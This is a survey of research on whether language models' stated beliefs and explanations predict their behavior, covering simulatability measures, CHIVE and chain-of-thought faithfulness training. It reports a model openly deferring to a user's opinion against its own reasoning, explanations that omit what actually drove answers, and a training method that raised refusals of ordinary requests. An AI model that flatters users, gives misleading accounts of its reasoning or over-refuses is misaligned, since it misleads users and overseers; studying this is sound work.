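The first and last columns show half the published figures, because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled these error rates so that random guessing would score 1. The doubling makes an error rate of 28 percent look like 55 percent. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the doubling but also halves the error rates for writing and editing, which were never doubled and really are around 40 percent.

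The post's better objection is that people also memorize definitions they can't apply. The experiment has no human comparison group, so the claim that no person would show this pattern is untested. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The rhyme example is persuasive, but we still don't know how often people would fail the other tasks.

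Some of those tasks required much more than understanding the concept. In one, the model had to illustrate two psychological biases while avoiding a third. In another, it had to write an example of a literary technique using a specified theme, form and word. A model could understand the technique and still miss one of the extra conditions.

Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that the failures reflect incoherent concepts, not just wrong ones. Their figures don't support this as a general explanation. DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted its own examples but made errors in half of its edits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself often and made the fewest errors in writing and editing. Incoherence may explain some of GPT-4o's failures, but R1 seems either to have applied wrong concepts consistently or to have failed for some other reason.

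Even with these objections, a model that defines a concept correctly and then misclassifies a quarter of the examples doesn't fully believe the definition in the dispositional sense. So a correct general statement in an explanation doesn't establish that the model will follow it elsewhere. But the evidence comes from fairly specialized concepts, and applying "metals conduct electricity" to a coin is much easier than writing a Shakespearean sonnet.

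### Do stated beliefs guide decisions?

The dispositional view suggests a more direct test, which is to ask a model what it believes and then see what it does. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b move through a small text maze to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In three cases they describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly reported that the way was blocked when asked separately.

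They also tried to measure how far the model's actions departed from its beliefs in general. They used probes to estimate where the model believed it was, and inferred from its moves which positions it preferred. The gap between its moves and the best move given those beliefs and preferences fell from 0.47 before reasoning to 0.27 after. But before reasoning, the inferred preferences predicted only 29 percent of new moves, compared with 25 percent for guessing among four directions. Some of that gap may therefore come from a bad estimate of what the model preferred. There are only three walls, but they are easier to interpret.

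In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient has a condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions helped predict the true diagnosis even when the stated probability was known, so the models acted on information that their reports left out. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) had proposed conditions that a model's internal state should meet to count as a belief. One is that the model uses that state, and Yamin and colleagues see their work as a way to test this condition.

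In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) provide the best evidence that capable models act on their beliefs. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three tasks: judging whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly the werewolf, and which version of a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate prompts, some about how likely the event was and others calling for a decision.

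Many of the decisions were the same choice in different words. For example, a model might be told to test a patient if the probability of disease is above one third, told that missing a case is twice as bad as a needless test, or offered a bet that wins two points if the patient has the disease and loses one if not. All three have the same threshold, so a model that assigns the disease a 40 percent probability should choose the test in the first two cases and take the bet in the third.

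Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief, lies behind all 16 answers. For a yes/no decision, they modeled the probability of a yes as

logit P(yes) = α + β · logit(z), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p)).

When β is positive, a stronger belief always makes a yes more likely. α and β together determine how strong the belief must be for a yes to be more likely than a no. They estimated z from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others.

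For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. With the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra, it made little difference whether a choice was presented as a threshold, a cost or a bet. Weaker models were less predictable and often required stronger evidence for a bet than for the equivalent medical rule. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90 percent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. Wu and colleagues found self-reports useless, but they tested older and mostly weaker models, and asked how sure the models were of their own answers rather than how likely an event was.

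These results make it harder to dismiss a strong model's stated beliefs as just words. However, they cover only uncertain yes/no questions in three areas, not the general statements that appear in entailment trees. For example, a model could hold a stable view about one patient's kidneys and still misapply the definition of kidney disease.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether a model's belief stays the same from one run to the next. They had two weaker models write several separate chains of thought about the same case, and asked for a probability several times after each one. About half of the variation in the probabilities came from differences between the chains. In such cases, the probability a model states after an explanation depends partly on that explanation, and may change if the model reasons about the case again.

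## Does an explanation of one answer predict the next answer?

If a model explains that a suit of armor conducts electricity because metals do, the explanation suggests that the model will say a copper coin conducts electricity too. To test whether an explanation is predictive in this way, someone reads it, predicts the model's answer to a related question, and then asks the model that question. The test doesn't require reading the model's activations or deciding what counts as a belief.

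### Counterfactual simulatability

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) uses the term *counterfactual simulatability* for how well an explanation lets an observer predict ("simulate") the model's answers to related questions ("counterfactuals"). (The hint tests that Chen and colleagues published in 2025 are a separate study.) If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, an observer should expect it to answer that penguins can fly too, even though penguins can't.

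GPT-4 once answered that it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. From this explanation, an observer would expect GPT-4 to answer that pork belly is also hard to find there, but it answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation would still have passed a check for entailment, because the first answer followed from it.

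The test works like this:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Other language models write up to ten follow-up questions whose answers the explanation might reveal.
3. Observers judge whether the explanation implies an answer to each follow-up. They have to accept its claims, even false ones, and use their own common sense for anything it leaves out. "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that the model will answer yes for pigs. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks, so the researchers drop that follow-up.
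4. The model answers the remaining follow-ups.

An explanation's *precision* is the share of these follow-ups on which the model answers as the observer predicted. Its *generality* is 1 minus the average similarity between the remaining follow-ups, so an explanation that applies to more varied questions scores higher. The two scores were unrelated.

Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to be more precise than post-hoc explanations, because the model writes its answer after the chain. They tested this on factual questions, with people as the observers, and on choices between two replies, with GPT-4 as the observer. They found no clear difference on either task:

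| Model and task | Precision, chain of thought | Precision, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, factual questions (StrategyQA) | 77.3% | 76.8% |
| GPT-4, factual questions (StrategyQA) | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| GPT-3.5, choosing the more helpful of two replies | 86.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4, choosing the more helpful of two replies | 93.0% | 91.5% |

A precision of 80 percent is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing gets half of the yes/no questions right and an observer who knows the facts could often predict a good model's answer without any explanation. Chen and colleagues measured only predictions made with the explanation, so their figures don't show how much it helped. The explanation's content did matter, however. When they made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, precision fell from 83.4 to 38.2 percent.

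They also found almost no correlation (about 0.02) between an explanation's precision and how plausible people found it. This extends Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about plausibility, since a convincing explanation need not be predictive either. However, each precision score is noisy because it comes from at most ten follow-ups, so the real correlation may be somewhat higher.

### The pea and the dollar bill

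Chen and colleagues gave the models writing the follow-ups sample questions, including whether a bee hummingbird could balance a scale with a single pea on it. The answer is no, because the bird weighs about 2 grams and the pea about 1 gram. The sample follow-up is whether a pea could balance a scale with a dollar bill on it. The sample prediction is that the model will answer yes, because a dollar bill also weighs about 1 gram.

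But the explanation doesn't mention a dollar bill. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct prediction requires knowing the model's belief about the bill's weight. If the model believes that a bill weighs half a gram, it will answer no, and the prediction will be wrong even though the model compared weights as it did before and used the same weight for the pea.

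Chen and colleagues have observers fill such gaps with their own knowledge, because asking the model about every missing fact would be slow and difficult. Their precision score therefore depends partly on whether the observer and the model share background beliefs. The same problem is easy to overlook in the copper coin example, where "Metals conduct electricity" predicts the answer only if the model also believes that copper is a metal. An explanation of one answer gives, at best, the beliefs behind that answer, and answering the next question may depend on other beliefs.

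### Measuring what the explanation adds

Mayne and colleagues reduce this problem by staying close to the original question. They turn records from existing datasets into short descriptions, such as a patient's age, blood pressure and type of chest pain, and ask a model for a yes/no judgment with an explanation. The counterfactual is another real record that differs in at most two features. (One of the seven datasets consists of moral dilemmas and works a little differently.)

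Five language models act as observers. Each predicts the model's answer to the counterfactual twice, first from the original question and answer alone, and then with the explanation as well. If A is the share of correct predictions, the *normalized simulatability gain* is

NSG = (A with explanation − A without explanation) / (1 − A without explanation).

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.80, the NSG is 0.10 / 0.30 = 0.33, so the explanation removed a third of the errors. An NSG of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no help, and a negative value means the explanation made predictions worse. Small changes in accuracy change the score a lot when there are few errors to remove. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 gives an NSG of 0.40, although only two more predictions in a hundred are correct.

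Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Explanations helped for every model, with an NSG between 11 and 37 percent. These are five of the results:

| Model | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
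| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Larger Qwen models' explanations were more predictive than those of smaller ones, but there was no such trend among the commercial models. The subject mattered more than model size. The average NSG was 42.8 percent for diabetes and 6.0 percent for the moral dilemmas, where one Gemma model's explanations made predictions much worse (−30.4 percent).

The explanation helped partly by reducing the observers' tendency to predict too often that the answer would change. When the model's answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17 to 39 percent of the time without the explanation and 12 to 20 percent with it. Stronger observers gained less. Accuracy rose from 65.0 to 76.9 percent for the weakest observer and from 79.4 to 84.2 percent for the strongest.

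These figures mix two kinds of explanation, because Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave its answer or its explanation first. For the Qwen models, they also compared the explanations written for the user with the separate chains of thought. The explanations for the user predicted answers better, even though they averaged 135 words and the chains averaged 722. The extra length may have made the important factors harder to find. The models had also been told to explain their answers to the user, but had not been asked to list the important factors in the chain.

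### A model's own explanation against another model's

An explanation could help simply because it discusses the case sensibly, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer.

| Model family | NSG with own explanation | NSG with another model's | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
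| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |

One case shows how a model's own explanation can predict its next answer better than another model's explanation. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave a company. GPT-5.2 emphasized how briefly the person had worked there, while Claude emphasized low pay, a junior position, age and education. In the counterfactual, the employee had been there longer and had more education. GPT-5.2 now predicted that the person would stay, but Claude didn't. All five observers predicted each model's answer correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other's.

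Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of themselves, which outside methods "cannot replicate". The advantage of a model's own explanation is statistically significant in every model family, but small. Another model's explanation produced 88 to 95 percent of the gain in observers' accuracy. If observers are right about 70 percent of the time without an explanation, the remaining gain is roughly 0.5 to 1.25 percentage points.

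The comparison also put the outside model at a disadvantage, because it was explaining its own answer rather than GPT-5.2's. An outsider who had studied many of GPT-5.2's past decisions might well have noticed that length of service influenced them.

### When every observer is wrong

For 5 to 15 percent of the pairs, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading the explanation. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of "not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve, again choosing the option that would kill the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

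Someone who relied on the stated principle would have predicted the second answer incorrectly. The explanation was at least incomplete, because it didn't mention that gender affected the choice. But omissions like this don't seem to explain most of the failures. When the task was to predict income, changing a person's education or occupation made it more likely that all observers would be wrong, but changing race, sex or age did not. Models may mostly have trouble describing how they weigh obviously relevant factors.

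Mayne and colleagues call these cases "highly misleading", but their count includes every pair on which all five observers were wrong with the explanation, even if they would also have been wrong without it. Some failures come from inconsistent answers. An observer who always knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer would have reached an NSG of only 77.8 percent, because the model doesn't always give that answer. The observers' actual NSG was 35.6 percent, so inconsistency accounts for about a third of the shortfall from a perfect score.

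### People gain more confidence than accuracy

The observers in that study were language models. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to follow-ups to StrategyQA questions. The study used both chains of thought and post-hoc explanations. Accuracy rose from 61.4 percent without the explanations to 63.4 percent with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions over 700 questions, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

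Participants did best when the follow-up question directly involved a criterion stated in the explanation, and had trouble when it changed a condition the explanation hadn't covered. Sometimes a persuasive detail led them to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant reasoned that because the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police work dangerous.

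The type of follow-up affected participants' accuracy far more than the explanation did. Without explanations, participants were right 36 percent of the time when the follow-up denied an assumption behind the original question, and 82 percent of the time when it only changed a word like "all" to "some". The choice of follow-ups therefore strongly affects how predictable a model seems.

Two language models acting as observers gained much more than people did. The stronger one gained 14.9 points from chains of thought and 15.6 from post-hoc explanations, and the weaker one gained 30.2 and 31.5. But these models could decline to predict, and before seeing an explanation the weaker one scored only 40.5 percent on one type of question, which is worse than guessing. Much of its gain probably came from declining less often. On the questions that people also answered, a language model's predictions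 matched theirs only about 60 percent of the time. Results with model observers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, may therefore not apply to people.

### Which kind of explanation predicts best?

The later study *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared chains of thought and post-hoc explanations with a method that alters parts of the input and records which changes most affect the output, without asking the model for reasons. Three small models answered a question about a passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The figures are the gains, in percentage points, in how often GPT-5-mini predicted the exact answer.

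| Explanation of the first answer | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Post-hoc explanation | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential words in the passage | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Pointing to the right sentence helped the observer far more than the model's own post-hoc explanation did. When another model rewrote the influential parts of the passage as a fluent sentence, the gain was only about 2 points.

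Chains of thought did best here, partly because both questions were about the same passage. In one example, the model wrote in its chain that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but not an Office of Eastern Medicine. The observer then correctly predicted that the model would decline to say when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain gave the observer information about the passage as much as about the model. Llama's chains also improved predictions of the other two models by an average of 18.2 points, about three-quarters of the gain for Llama itself.

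Neither chains nor post-hoc explanations are more predictive in general. Chen and colleagues found them about equally predictive on StrategyQA, as did Hong and Roth's first study, but chains were much more predictive on questions about passages. A chain seems to help most when the next question uses the same material.

### Explaining surprises in real conversations

In these studies, researchers chose the questions. In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, presented CHIVE, a system that looks for unexpected behavior in responses to real users' prompts and investigates it:

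1. It runs a model 30 times on each of tens of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations.
2. An investigator, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
3. The investigator tests 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how each one changes the rate of the behavior.
4. Another model judges whether these experiments support the proposed explanation.

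One prompt contained a programming function called randomNum(max, min), which multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by the first parameter, rounds down, and adds the second. randomNum(10, 2) therefore returns values from 2 to 11, but in 26 of 30 runs Gemma-3-27B wrote that it returns values from 2 to 9, or made a similar mistake. When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 runs. The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. Gemma apparently relied more on the names than on the arithmetic.

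Karvonen and colleagues use the measured effects of the edits as the ground truth, rather than CHIVE's written explanations, because many of the explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. An observer reads the conversation and a claim that a certain edit would change the behavior, then estimates how likely the claim is to be true. A claim counts as true if the edit changed the rate of the behavior by at least 50 percentage points, and false if the change was 15 points or less. They leave out the cases in between.

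They used this to test three tools that read activations. One is a model trained to answer questions about activations, one describes activations in words, and one breaks them into features, much as attribution graphs do. All three had helped researchers find behavior deliberately trained into a model. The observer, Claude Opus 4.8, did no better with any of them than with the conversation alone. Observer models from OpenAI and Google didn't benefit either, nor did Opus after another model spent a night trying to improve the instructions.

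The tools usually detected both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but not the connection between them. When an edit changed the behavior, the tool that describes activations in words stated the causal link only 0.6 percent of the time. For the function, knowing that the model represents "maximum" and "a range of values" isn't enough, because the observer can already see both in the text. Deliberately trained behavior is easier to find with these tools, since it often shows up as a concept that isn't in the conversation.

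The observer could not change the prompt or the activations, because that would be running the experiment. So the test is not evidence against interventions like those used to check attribution graphs.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Mayne and colleagues found that models' own explanations help observers, while Karvonen and colleagues found that their tools, which give observers readings of activations, don't. The tasks also differ. A description of a patient has a short list of features, and an explanation that names the important ones is useful for the next patient. In a real conversation, almost anything could matter, and CHIVE is designed to select behavior that is hard to anticipate.

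The distance between the original question and the edited one is harder to compare. For Qwen3-32B, Mayne and colleagues found that the NSG fell as they allowed counterfactuals to differ in up to one, three and then five features. CHIVE's edits can be just as small, since renaming two parameters changes only a few words. But a sensible explanation of the function would have no reason to mention the names, so in a conversation the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether an explanation still helps predict the answer.

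The two studies differ most in their baselines. In Mayne and colleagues' baseline, observers saw only the question and a yes-or-no answer. CHIVE's observer was a much stronger model and saw the studied model's whole response, including any reasons it gave. CHIVE's result is less surprising given the finding that strong observers gain less from explanations, because a tool has to add something that a very capable reader couldn't get from the conversation.

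The studies disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. The models predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves, which suggests that they have no privileged access to their own behavior. But each had learned from the other's behavior, unlike the outside models in Mayne and colleagues' study. This training may have erased a small advantage from self-knowledge, or the test may have been too small to detect one.

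### Training models to write predictive explanations

Developers can train a model using a score for how well its explanations help an observer predict its answers to related questions. Hase and Potts (2026) did this with chains of thought in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. An observer reads a question and the model's chain and answer, then predicts how the model would answer a related question. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its chain until the observer predicts correctly. The model is then trained to produce the new chain and avoid the old one.

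They first tried this with planted cues, where the related question is the same question without the cue. On questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the observer detected only 12 percent of the answers that the cue had changed before any training. After training, it detected 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. The main result is a 35-point gain on a score that combines detections and false alarms. Just telling models to write faithful chains worked much less well.

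In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's donut and suggested that it wasn't. Before training, the model noted the user's opinion but gave other reasons for agreeing. After training, it argued that eating the donut was inconsiderate, but wrote that it would "adjust my response to align with your perspective" and still agreed with the user. The training made the model's chain of thought show that it was deferring to the user, but didn't make it defer less.

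The gain was only about 2 points on ordinary related questions, which might replace "most" with "least" or ask about a different object. Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer couldn't just rely on its own knowledge. On two of the four datasets, predictions improved only because the answers became more predictable, and the chains helped no more than before. Training on cues didn't improve predictions on ordinary questions, and it barely helped with cues *against* an answer, such as a note marking one option as incorrect. Training on ordinary questions didn't improve predictions on questions with cues either.

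Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a narrower task, answering yes or no when asked whether a particular edit would change their behavior. The improvement was broader, extending to new conversations, conversations from a different source, and kinds of planted hints absent from their training. The models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same text, but not clearly better.

Training models to write open-ended explanations worked less well, although this task is more useful because an explanation could point to a cause that nobody had thought to ask about. A model with 397 billion parameters improved from 59 to 68 percent accuracy at recognizing when a hint had influenced it, but one with 8 billion did not improve. On new conversations, explanations from trained models helped weak observers but misled strong ones with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

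Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, studied general rules for a whole class of requests instead of explanations of single answers. Their method can change either the rule or the model's behavior to make the two match. They first tested it on a model that had learned to simulate flips of 100 named coins with different biases, but could report the biases of only the half it had also been told about. The researchers rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fit its own flips. On 40 coins whose biases it had not been told, the R² between stated and actual frequencies rose from −0.23, which is worse than always stating the average, to 0.65.

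They then asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model when it would refuse requests on sensitive subjects. Changing the rules raised the NSG from −0.09 to 0.81. Another model wrote requests that Llama should refuse under Llama's own rules. Llama refused 36 percent of them before training and 92 percent afterward.

Changing the behavior instead reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 15 to 0.5 percent, but refusals of ordinary requests rose from 1 to 10 percent. The NSG was −0.29, so the rules still made predictions worse. Pres and colleagues also had to stop the models from settling on rules like "be safe", which agree with almost any behavior and are therefore useless for predicting it.

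### Does a good prediction make an explanation faithful?

A faithful explanation can fail to help an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs, although Mayne and colleagues start from the principle that it should help and describe an NSG of 1 as perfectly faithful. The observer may already know what the model will answer, the answer to the next question may depend on an unstated belief about dollar bills, or the model may not answer consistently. Chen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model's raw weights, which describe exactly how it works but which no person could use to predict an answer.

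An unfaithful explanation can also predict well. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its explanation described carrying the 1, but it had combined a rough estimate of the sum with a calculation of the last digit. Either account predicts that it will get the next sum right. They may also predict the same mistakes, since an answer of 85 could come from a forgotten carry or from a bad estimate combined with the correct last digit.

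The swapped explanations are evidence that this happens in practice. Another model's explanation gives that model's reasons, which may differ from those of the model the observer is trying to predict, yet it produced about nine-tenths of the gain. An observer can evidently learn a lot about how models in general judge a heart patient without learning how this particular model did.

A failed prediction can be more informative. GPT-5.2's choice to swerve shows that the principle of not taking active measures doesn't always settle its decisions when the numbers are equal. It doesn't show whether the principle played any part in the first choice. To find that out, researchers would have to intervene on the model's activations while it made that choice.

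## Can a model's understanding of a whole topic be drawn out?

Weir and colleagues complain that chains of thought and entailment trees "do little to convey the model's overall understanding" of a topic. They say the same of belief graphs like those in REFLEX, which cover more statements but still only one question at a time. Someone who had read the armor explanation and fifty others about electricity would still have to work out which principles the model relies on repeatedly.

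Their solution is the microtheory, a term from formal logic. Around 1990, researchers divided large collections of logical statements into small sets, each about one topic and based on shared assumptions. The new version uses ordinary sentences instead of logical statements, and entailment instead of formal proof. A set of questions, such as a few dozen exam questions about force and gravity, defines the topic.

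### From exam questions to a list of principles

The method has five steps:

1. GPT-4 reads a multiple-choice question, with each option rewritten as a statement. It lists facts that would help to prove the options, then chooses an option and writes an entailment tree for it. The researchers keep the facts and discard the tree.
2. The model sorts the facts into general ones and ones that apply only to that question. A fact like "the man is running" is dropped.
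3. A program removes near-duplicates. A trained classifier then looks for pairs in which one fact implies the other, and the implied fact is dropped.
4. TreeWise, a separate program that searches for entailment trees, tries to prove the answer to each training question from the remaining facts. It may find several proofs with different leaves.
5. A selection rule picks a fixed number of facts, from 25 to 1,000, based on those proofs.

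Weir and colleagues did this for school science, using 854 training questions, and for medical licensing exams, using 641. GPT-4 produced 20,561 general facts for science, and removing duplicates and facts implied by others left 8,722. The same filtering reduced the medical facts from 16,722 to 10,908. Well over half of the remaining science facts never appeared in a proof.

Many of the most-used science facts are the sort of principle the method is meant to find. For example, "the earth turns on its axis from west to east once every 24 hours" appeared in proofs for 22 questions. But the two most-used medical facts describe particular patients. The first, which appeared in proofs for 45 questions, is about "the severe smoker with an estimated 40 pack-year history", and the second is about "the man's history of long-term smoking". Step 2 should have removed both, but they ended up in a 100-fact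 microtheory.

### Three rules that choose differently

The selection rules differ in what they count. The *usage* rule picks the facts that appear in proofs for the most questions. The *full coverage* rule picks the set that completely proves the most answers. The *partial coverage* rule also gives credit for part of a proof. If M is the chosen set and L is the set of leaves of one proof, a question's score is the largest value of

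|M ∩ L| / |L|

among all its proofs, and the rule maximizes the sum of these scores.

Here is a made-up example with six questions and room for only two facts. Four questions ask whether an object conducts electricity: a suit of armor, a copper coin, a steel nail and a silver spoon. For each, TreeWise finds a proof that combines the rule "metals conduct electricity" with a fact about the object, such as "a suit of armor is made of metal". For the first three objects, it also finds a proof with a differently worded rule, "current passes easily through metal objects". The other two questions are about day and night, and each needs both "the Earth turns once every 24 hours" and "a place has daylight while it faces the sun".

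| Chosen pair | Total uses | Answers fully proved | Sum of partial scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both rules about metal | 4 + 3 = **7** | 0 | 4 × ½ = 2 |
| Both facts about day and night | 2 + 2 = 4 | **2** | 2 × 1 = 2 |
| "Metals conduct electricity" and "the Earth turns once every 24 hours" | 4 + 2 = 6 | 0 | 4 × ½ + 2 × ½ = **3** |

The usage rule selects the first pair, in which one statement repeats the other. Full coverage selects the second, which leaves out electricity. Partial coverage selects the third, or an equally scored pair that combines the same rule about metal with the other fact about daylight. The third pair includes a principle from each subject but can't prove any answer without further facts, such as what armor is made of.

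Weir and colleagues accept this, because no short list can include every fact about every object. They therefore test microtheories together with Wikipedia, and in medicine also with textbooks. These sources are meant to supply the remaining facts.

Partial coverage reduces repetition but doesn't eliminate it. The 100-fact science microtheory still includes at least three versions of the fact that traits pass from parents to offspring through genes or reproduction. A 200-fact version includes several statements of Newton's second law, that force equals mass times acceleration. TreeWise searched only two levels deep for science proofs, and Weir and colleagues suggest that it would have needed longer proofs to get from the law alone to each answer. If so, the law is repeated because of how the search works, and we can't conclude that GPT-4 stores each version separately.

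### What the facts add to Wikipedia

The first test measured how often TreeWise could prove the correct answers to new questions entirely from the available text. With Wikipedia alone, it proved 84 percent of the science answers. Adding all of GPT-4's general facts raised this to 92 percent, and about three-quarters of the facts in those proofs came from GPT-4. Microtheories of 1,000 facts did about as well as the 12,657-fact version of WorldTree, the hand-written science collection behind EntailmentBank. In medicine, larger microtheories supplied more of the facts in the proofs but didn't clearly increase the number of answers proved.

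The second test was whether TreeWise chose the right answer more often:

| Added to Wikipedia | Correct science answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.2% |
| 1,000 selected facts | 73% |
| All general facts, before duplicates were removed | 78% |

There were 249 test questions, so the gain from the 1,000 selected facts was about ten more correct answers. Adding 100 or 500 facts generally didn't help, and it made little difference which of the three rules had picked them. The full collection helped most, but it is much too long to read as a summary of what GPT-4 knows.

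For the third test, two senior medical students rated 314 medical facts from 1 to 5 for how essential they were to the exam. They gave the same rating 86 percent of the time before discussing their differences. Facts chosen by partial coverage averaged at least 4 at every size, 0.6 to 1.2 points higher than facts chosen at random. A rating of 4 means a fact is relevant exam content but not specific enough to settle a question.

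This is good evidence that the selection finds important facts. It is weaker evidence that they are true, because the scale combines truth with usefulness. A fact could get a 2 for being partly false or for being common knowledge, so the averages don't show how many statements in the lists were false.

### How many questions does a topic need?

Weir and colleagues also propose a measure of how much of a topic a microtheory covers, called *p-relevance*. A microtheory is relevant to a question if GPT-4o rates at least one of its facts as essential to the right answer, and it is p-relevant if it is relevant to p percent of questions on the topic. A 90-relevant microtheory therefore contains an essential fact for nine out of ten questions, but it may not contain enough facts to answer them. For example, the armor question would count as covered even if the only relevant fact in the microtheory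 were "metals conduct electricity."

Based on a curve fitted to results from training sets of different sizes, reaching 90-relevance would take an estimated 940 training questions in science and 8,950 in medicine. These estimates are for the whole collection of generated facts, so a shorter selection would do worse. A proposed explanation for the difference is that school science applies a few principles over and over, while medical exams often ask about isolated details, such as the symptoms of a rare disease. Medicine has general principles too, such as that the body tries to keep its internal environment stable, but few questions depend on them.

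The number of questions needed also depends on how broad the topic is. The estimate of 8,950 is for the entire exam dataset. The main experiments covered only four groups of related medical questions, and there the facts from 641 training questions were relevant to 93 percent of test questions. A microtheory of kidney disease might therefore need far fewer than 8,950 questions.

Still, a 100-fact microtheory was relevant to far more of the science questions (72.3 percent) than the medical ones (30.1 percent), even though the medical questions came from fewer groups. Science is also harder to compress than one would expect from these figures. TreeWise could prove the answers to 744 of the science training questions, but fully proving all of them took at least 800 facts, more than one per question.

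### Is this the model's overall understanding?

Weir and colleagues describe microtheories as the first attempt to distill a model's overall understanding of a topic. Their experiments show that GPT-4 can write useful general statements and that the method can find the most reusable ones. But there are several reasons to doubt that these statements represent how GPT-4 understands the topic.

First, the method favors true beliefs, because it selects facts for a microtheory for helping to prove correct answers. Suppose GPT-4 believed, as the model behind Entailer did, that desert plants grow close together to conserve water. That belief leads to a wrong answer, so the method would probably leave it out. A false belief gets in only if it also supports a right answer, so a microtheory is a poor place to look for what a model misunderstands.

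Another reason is that TreeWise constructs the proofs, using a fine-tuned version of ChatGPT to check the steps. The proofs show what TreeWise infers from GPT-4's statements combined with Wikipedia. GPT-4 might combine the same facts differently or answer without them. When Weir and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with facts from the model Mixtral, TreeWise could prove 74 percent of the training answers, compared with 88 percent using GPT-4's facts. This could be because Mixtral has less medical knowledge, or because it lists fewer facts when asked (it produced 11,082).

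Nobody checked whether GPT-4 would also affirm these statements when asked. The method lacks Entailer's check that the model judges each statement true and REFLEX's search for contradictions between statements. Even a statement the model affirms may not guide its answers, since some models defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them.

The evaluations measure how well the facts support correct answers, not how well they predict GPT-4's answers. A better test of understanding would give an observer the microtheory and ask them to predict GPT-4's answers to new questions, including the ones it gets wrong. If the observer did better with GPT-4's microtheory than with WorldTree or another model's microtheory, GPT-4's microtheory would contain something specific to GPT-4. Otherwise, it might just be a good summary of school science.

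### Choosing a few explanations to represent the rest

An older approach keeps the local explanations and helps people choose which ones to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed one such method, SP-LIME, along with LIME in 2016. It first explains many predictions and scores each input feature, such as a word, by how often and how strongly it appears in those explanations. It then picks a few cases that together cover as many important features as possible. If ten explanations depend on the word "sneezing", SP-LIME shows one of them and fills the rest of its selection with cases that cover other features.

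This is similar to choosing facts for a microtheory, but SP-LIME's explanations come from altering the input and observing how the output changes, so they are tied to the classifier's behavior. Ribeiro and colleagues asked people which of two text classifiers would do better on new data. People chose correctly more often when shown cases picked by SP-LIME than when shown random ones.

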